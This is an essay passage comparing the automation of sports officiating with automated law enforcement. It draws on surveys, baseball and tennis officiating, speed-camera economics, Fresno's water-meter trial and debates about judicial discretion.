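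In 2021 Helberger and Zarouali surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 Dutch people, using statements based partly on the six values. Asked who would be fairer, 53% chose a human referee and 47% an AI. But 72% agreed that sport is human and that referees should be too, and 52% agreed that opposing the referee's decisions is part of the game. Only 25% thought AI referees would make matches more exciting. The statement closest to dignity was that an AI should not judge human athletes, with which 35% agreed and 35% disagreed.

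Humanity and, to a lesser degree, drama have public support, while dignity has much less. The survey also suggests that these values are compatible with some automation. While 83% wanted a human to be ultimately in control, 63% wanted an AI to check the human referee, and 62% said they were at least fairly likely to accept an AI referee's decision. Most respondents had probably never watched a match with a fully automated referee, so they were predicting their own reactions. The survey can't show whether they would stop watching if a league ignored their preferences.

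Values also don't easily explain what happened in tennis, where drama and humanity seemed to matter as much as anywhere but did not save the line judges. One possible reason is that tennis kept the chair umpire, so players still have a person to argue with. Another possibility is that players never had much opportunity to influence a line call. A catcher can frame a pitch, but a tennis player can't make a ball look as if it bounced somewhere else. If so, human officials may be protected by the skills that other people have built around their mistakes. Support for human officials could then come from self-interest as much as a shared value, since full automation would make a catcher's framing worthless.

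Concern for umpires' dignity may even be a reason to automate fully. MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation because they would no longer face scrutiny over every call. Under the challenge system, the crowd watches a machine correct the umpire about twice a game.

South Korea is the hardest case for both accounts. Baseball has the same catchers and arguments with umpires there, but the Korean league automated every ball and strike call two years before MLB introduced challenges. Impatience with resistance can't explain why MLB, which started testing earlier, automated less, nor can a love of baseball's imperfections explain why the Korean league went further. Kamino and colleagues mention a suggestion that South Korean society has come to care more about fairness. If that is correct, how far a league automates depends partly on the country's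 values as well as the sport's.

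## What can sport teach about automating the law?

Jones and Levy claim only that the six values "might fruitfully inform" our understanding of public attitudes outside sport. This does not settle whether a city should install speed cameras.

Jones told Popular Science that sports' governing bodies are "constantly having to ask themselves what their sport is", while legal institutions get less practice at asking what their rules are for. MLB's seven years of trials support this.

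Calo thinks imperfect enforcement may matter in law too, and gave jaywalking as an example. In 2017 it was illegal in both Seattle and New York, but the police in New York were much less likely to enforce the law. In practice, the two cities had different rules, and cameras that caught every jaywalker would have imposed a new one on New Yorkers. (New York has since legalised jaywalking.) Calo also said that people find "a meaning in the decision being made by a person", even where a machine might be fairer.

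### Laws written for lenient enforcement

Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, uses Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland to illustrate what he calls "optimal hypocrisy". The posted limit is 55 mph, but a driver who kept to it would risk being hit from behind. The strict law satisfies activists, while weak enforcement, which is harder to see, spares the larger number of moderate voters. If he is right, leniency is part of the political bargain behind the law, and perfect enforcement would undo that bargain without a vote.

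A hypothetical example shows how large the change can be. Suppose a speeding ticket costs $100, the police catch 1% of offences, and a driver speeds about once a week, or 50 times a year. On average, the driver gets a ticket every two years and pays $50 a year. If cameras then catch every offence and the driver keeps speeding as often, the driver pays $5,000 a year. If drivers also lose their licence after four tickets within three years, much as in Britain, this driver will lose it in a month.

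Most drivers would slow down, of course. Let b be the value to the driver of speeding on a particular trip, p the chance of getting caught and F the fine. A driver who thinks only about money will speed when

b > pF.

The right-hand side rises from $1 to $100 when p goes from 1% to 100%. Someone who used to speed to save $10 worth of time will now stop, which may be what the legislature wanted. A parent rushing a sick child to hospital will still speed and now certainly get a ticket. To keep the average penalty per offence the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to 0.01 × $100, or $1.

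Fining every speeder $1 is in one way fairer than the old system, in which one in a hundred paid a lot. But the fine might start to look like a toll for the right to speed. So perfect detection doesn't have to be harsh, but somebody should reconsider the penalty when detection becomes perfect.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators probably drafted many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and therefore selective. In an earlier experiment, presented at We Robot in 2013, they asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets,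 using the speeds a Toyota Prius had recorded on an hour-long commute and a file of speed limits for the route. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave some of the others a specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The programmers all had the same data, but *Strict-ish liability?*, from Practical Ethics, reports that their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues say a typical driver could collect more than 500 tickets in one trip, on a route where the police stationed two cars at most and often none.

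Much of the disagreement was about how to count offences. A driver who stays above the limit for ten minutes could be charged with one offence or several hundred. This question doesn't arise for an officer with a radar gun, who measures the speed once. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate, and hills had pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set correctly. Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes on condition that she could build in a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

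The experiment shows that someone has to settle the counting question, and that if legislators don't, a programmer will. MLB learned much the same when it coded the strike zone. But a legislature could settle the question in a sentence, and no city is likely to issue tickets using unreviewed student code.

Golf offers a partial remedy: it no longer adds a scorecard penalty when players didn't know they had broken a rule. A traffic authority could similarly treat all the violations a driver commits before the first notice arrives as a single offence, since a driver with 500 tickets would learn about the first only after committing the other 499.

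*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) extends the worry to serious crime. A filtered dragnet is a digital search that starts from the details of a crime, such as DNA or the phones near the scene, and can hide everyone's identity from the police until it finds a very likely culprit. Hiding identities answers the usual objection that mass surveillance exposes innocent people. The article still calls these searches dangerous, "precisely because they detect crime too well". It also acknowledges that many communities suffer because the police solve so few crimes, which is easy to forget when the examples are jaywalking and speeding.

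### Fresno's water meters

The best evidence of how people respond to perfect enforcement comes from Fresno, California. The city allowed residents to water outdoors on only three nights a week in summer, and five part-time "water cops" enforced the rule. The city's smart meters could have detected every violation, but it didn't use them for enforcement. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households apparently broke the restrictions at least once, and the city punished 0.4% of violations.

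*Man versus Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports on a randomised trial conducted with the city from July to September 2018. An early abstract, *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*, gives the sample as 88,905 households in 12 groups. Water cops still policed some households, while meters automatically detected violations at others. The researchers also varied the size of the fines and, for the automated groups, how much water a household could use before the city presumed it was watering outdoors.

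Automated enforcement raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%, and some of the savings lasted after the trial ended. But the number of households phoning the utility rose by 654%, and calls that were clearly complaints or disputes rose by 1,102%. The city suspended the fines, weakened the watering rules, then adopted new rules that nearly outlawed automated enforcement, and went back to using water cops.

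The chance of detection had risen 250-fold, but most of the violations continued, at least over three months. Lower fines made no difference to violations, water use or complaints. This fits poorly with the simple formula above, which predicts that people break a rule more often when the fine is smaller. It also suggests that cutting the penalty may not be enough to make perfect enforcement acceptable.

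We can't tell from the Fresno trial whether people objected to the machine or to getting caught. Complaints rose by 1,102%, to about 12 times as many as before, but the share of households fined rose about 140-fold. There were therefore far fewer complaints for each fine, which suggests that people objected to the fines themselves. Human inspectors who caught everyone might have been just as unpopular, but no group in the trial faced perfect enforcement by people.

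Custom fits Fresno best of Jones and Levy's values, since residents had grown used to a rule that the city hardly enforced, but an explanation based on self-interest fits at least as well. Wealthy households and heavy water users complained more often than others, although automated enforcement reduced water use by roughly the same percentage across income groups. A city that judges public attitudes by the calls it receives will give these people's views too much weight.

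### Judging fairness

Whether a car was speeding or a sprinkler was on is mostly a question of fact, but courts also have to decide what a person deserves. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which puts standardisation above discretion. A judge who gives a shorter sentence because of the defendant's circumstances is practising equitable justice. The US federal sentencing guidelines, which derive a recommended range from a table, are a form of codified justice that long predates modern AI.

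Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to push courts towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. They also expect it to change what judges and the public value, so that people who get used to standardised decisions may come to prefer them. Something similar may have happened in tennis. If so, a study of what people resist today is a poor guide to what they will resist in 20 years.

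Jones and Levy fear that a more automated legal system would be harder to understand and would alienate people. According to the Jotwell review of their article, they also worry that automation may limit how far the rules can evolve. The prospect of machines enforcing formal rules perfectly gives them "a new appreciation of imperfect enforcement". They consider several responses, including writing equitable exceptions into the software and dividing the work between people and machines, and find difficulties with each. They think the most promising response is for government to do more to shape the market for these systems.

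Soccer already divides decisions between the video assistant referee (VAR) and the referee on the field. Madison, who wrote the Jotwell review, explains that VAR generally settles factual questions, such as whether a goal was scored, but only advises the referee on penalty kicks and ejections. A violent tackle sometimes earns a penalty kick and sometimes doesn't, because the referee also considers what outcome would be just. This division of decisions makes soccer a serious omission from Jones and Levy's paper. Madison's *Fair Play* (2021) uses the soccer referee as a stand-in for a judge and VAR for the algorithms that assist judges.

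Chief Justice John Roberts made the more famous comparison, with baseball, when he said that a judge's job is to "call balls and strikes". Tallarita describes this as perhaps the most successful metaphor in modern legal discourse. It suits a judge deciding whether someone filed a document on time, but Madison's referee is a better model for a judge passing sentence or deciding whether a driver was reckless.

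Madison overstates the contrast between sports. In an interview summarised by Pitt Law, he says soccer gives referees a degree of discretion not found in other professional sports. But football officials also use judgment when they call holding, and baseball umpires have long adjusted the strike zone to the situation. His objection is stronger as a point about technology. Most of the machines in Jones and Levy's four cases determine where a ball or a foot was, so the cases offer little evidence about how people would react to a machine that judged fairness, which would probably meet more resistance.

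Leaving questions of fairness to a person may not be enough, either. US Soccer appealed against the suspension that the American forward Folarin Balogun received for a red card at the 2026 World Cup. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, US Soccer argued that the repeated use of freeze-frames in the VAR review had made the foul look worse than it was. If so, the video influenced a judgment that soccer had reserved for the referee. A jury that watches a shooting frame by frame may be influenced in the same way.

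### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike criminal defendants, professional players choose to compete under the rules that govern them, and in baseball they had seats on the committee that approved the challenge system. Defendants' mistakes and misfortunes also don't exist for anyone's enjoyment. In a game, a bad call that hurts one team helps the other, and over a long season most teams get some of each. But a driver wrongly fined for speeding gets nothing back when a real speeder escapes.

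Sport can still provide evidence about which rules work, even where it can't show that they are just. For example, a football team loses ten yards when one of its players is caught holding. Studying such penalties might reveal whether punishing a group makes its members restrain one another, but it wouldn't justify fining a driver's family for the driver's offense.

Bias is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to defend the sporting chance in law, because the police don't give everyone the same chance. Hartzog and colleagues, who favour keeping human discretion, acknowledge this. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who points out that officers' stereotypes do unusual damage because of the power officers hold, and that repeated stops can alienate a whole racial or ethnic group. Officers also often use a traffic offence as a pretext to stop someone and look for evidence of other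 crimes. Cameras could remove the need for many of these stops.

Umpires' favouritism towards star batters shrank in the first season of automated ball-strike (ABS) challenges, but automation won't necessarily reduce bias in policing, which is much more severe. A city can put most of its cameras in poor neighbourhoods, and a biased assumption in the software will affect every case the same way.

Drama and adversity are the hardest of the six values to defend in law. A defendant has no duty to entertain the public, and a wrongful conviction is a terrible way to test someone's character. The best argument for drama is that contested trials keep the public interested in how the law works, but a trial can be open and contested without a high risk of error. For adversity, Robohub reports Conti's suggestion that perfect enforcement would defeat people who take risks for some gain, and that society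 may want to preserve such behaviour. This is more persuasive for a street trader without a permit than for a speeding driver, who endangers other people.

Custom has a much better claim to protection. When nearly everyone breaks a rule and little harm follows, the rule may be out of date, and perfect enforcement could suppress the behaviour that would have revealed this. But a custom can be deadly, as drink-driving was when many people thought it normal, so legislators would still have to decide which customs to protect.

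The other three values still apply in law, though there they mostly protect different people. Integrity in golf depends on players who could cheat and don't. Hartzog and colleagues similarly argue that a society in which machines force everyone to comply is no longer "law-abiding". That is true of a car that can't exceed the speed limit, but less true of a speed camera, since drivers who know about the camera can still choose to speed and pay the fine. Hartzog drew a related distinction at We Robot, saying that perfect prevention is even more troubling than perfect enforcement.

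Human involvement matters in sport largely because spectators enjoy watching people, whereas in law it matters because defendants have an interest in reaching someone who can understand an excuse. American law sometimes excuses a person who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm, and a parent speeding to hospital needs somebody to hear that defence. In law, dignity also matters more for the accused than for the official, and this may favour automated enforcement. A ticket in the post is less humiliating than a roadside stop, particularly for a driver whom the police have singled out by race.

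### Borrowing procedures

The ways sports combine people and machines may teach more about automating the law than fans' reasons for disliking robot referees. Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one stage should deliberately preserve human involvement, with its inefficiency, in another. They describe a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 possible red-light violations from the city's cameras each morning and rejected around 20% of them. Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that would give up most of the benefits of cameras. It barred automated traffic enforcement unless an officer was at the scene, saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

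In baseball's challenge system, the machine checks the umpire, and only on request, whereas in Modesto an officer checked every accusation the machine made before it became a ticket. Checking only on request would be a poor model for fines, because many people fined wrongly won't know they have grounds to appeal or won't have the time. The weakness of Modesto's system is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. An officer with 400 cases to check might reject far fewer.

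Appeals are easier in baseball, where a batter gets a ruling within seconds. The law professor Harry Surden, who moderated the We Robot session on the coding experiment, suggested a similar standard for automated enforcement. After an audience member complained about the software that removes videos from YouTube, he said that appealing should be as easy as the takedown itself. Few traffic courts would meet that standard for contesting a ticket.

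The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman finds a lesson for criminal justice in the NFL's standard for video review. He argues that deferring to an original call that is very probably wrong overlooks important reasons for correcting it. Appeal courts face the same question when they decide how far to defer to a trial court's findings.

Berman also uses replay to argue that criminal trials should have two verdicts of acquittal. An NFL referee announces that a call is "confirmed" if the video shows it was right, and that it "stands" if the video is inconclusive. A verdict of "not guilty", by contrast, covers both a defendant who is clearly innocent and one whom the jury strongly suspects. Scottish juries long had a choice between "not guilty" and "not proven". But the weaker acquittal could leave a person under suspicion for life, whereas the distinction in football doesn't affect the score.
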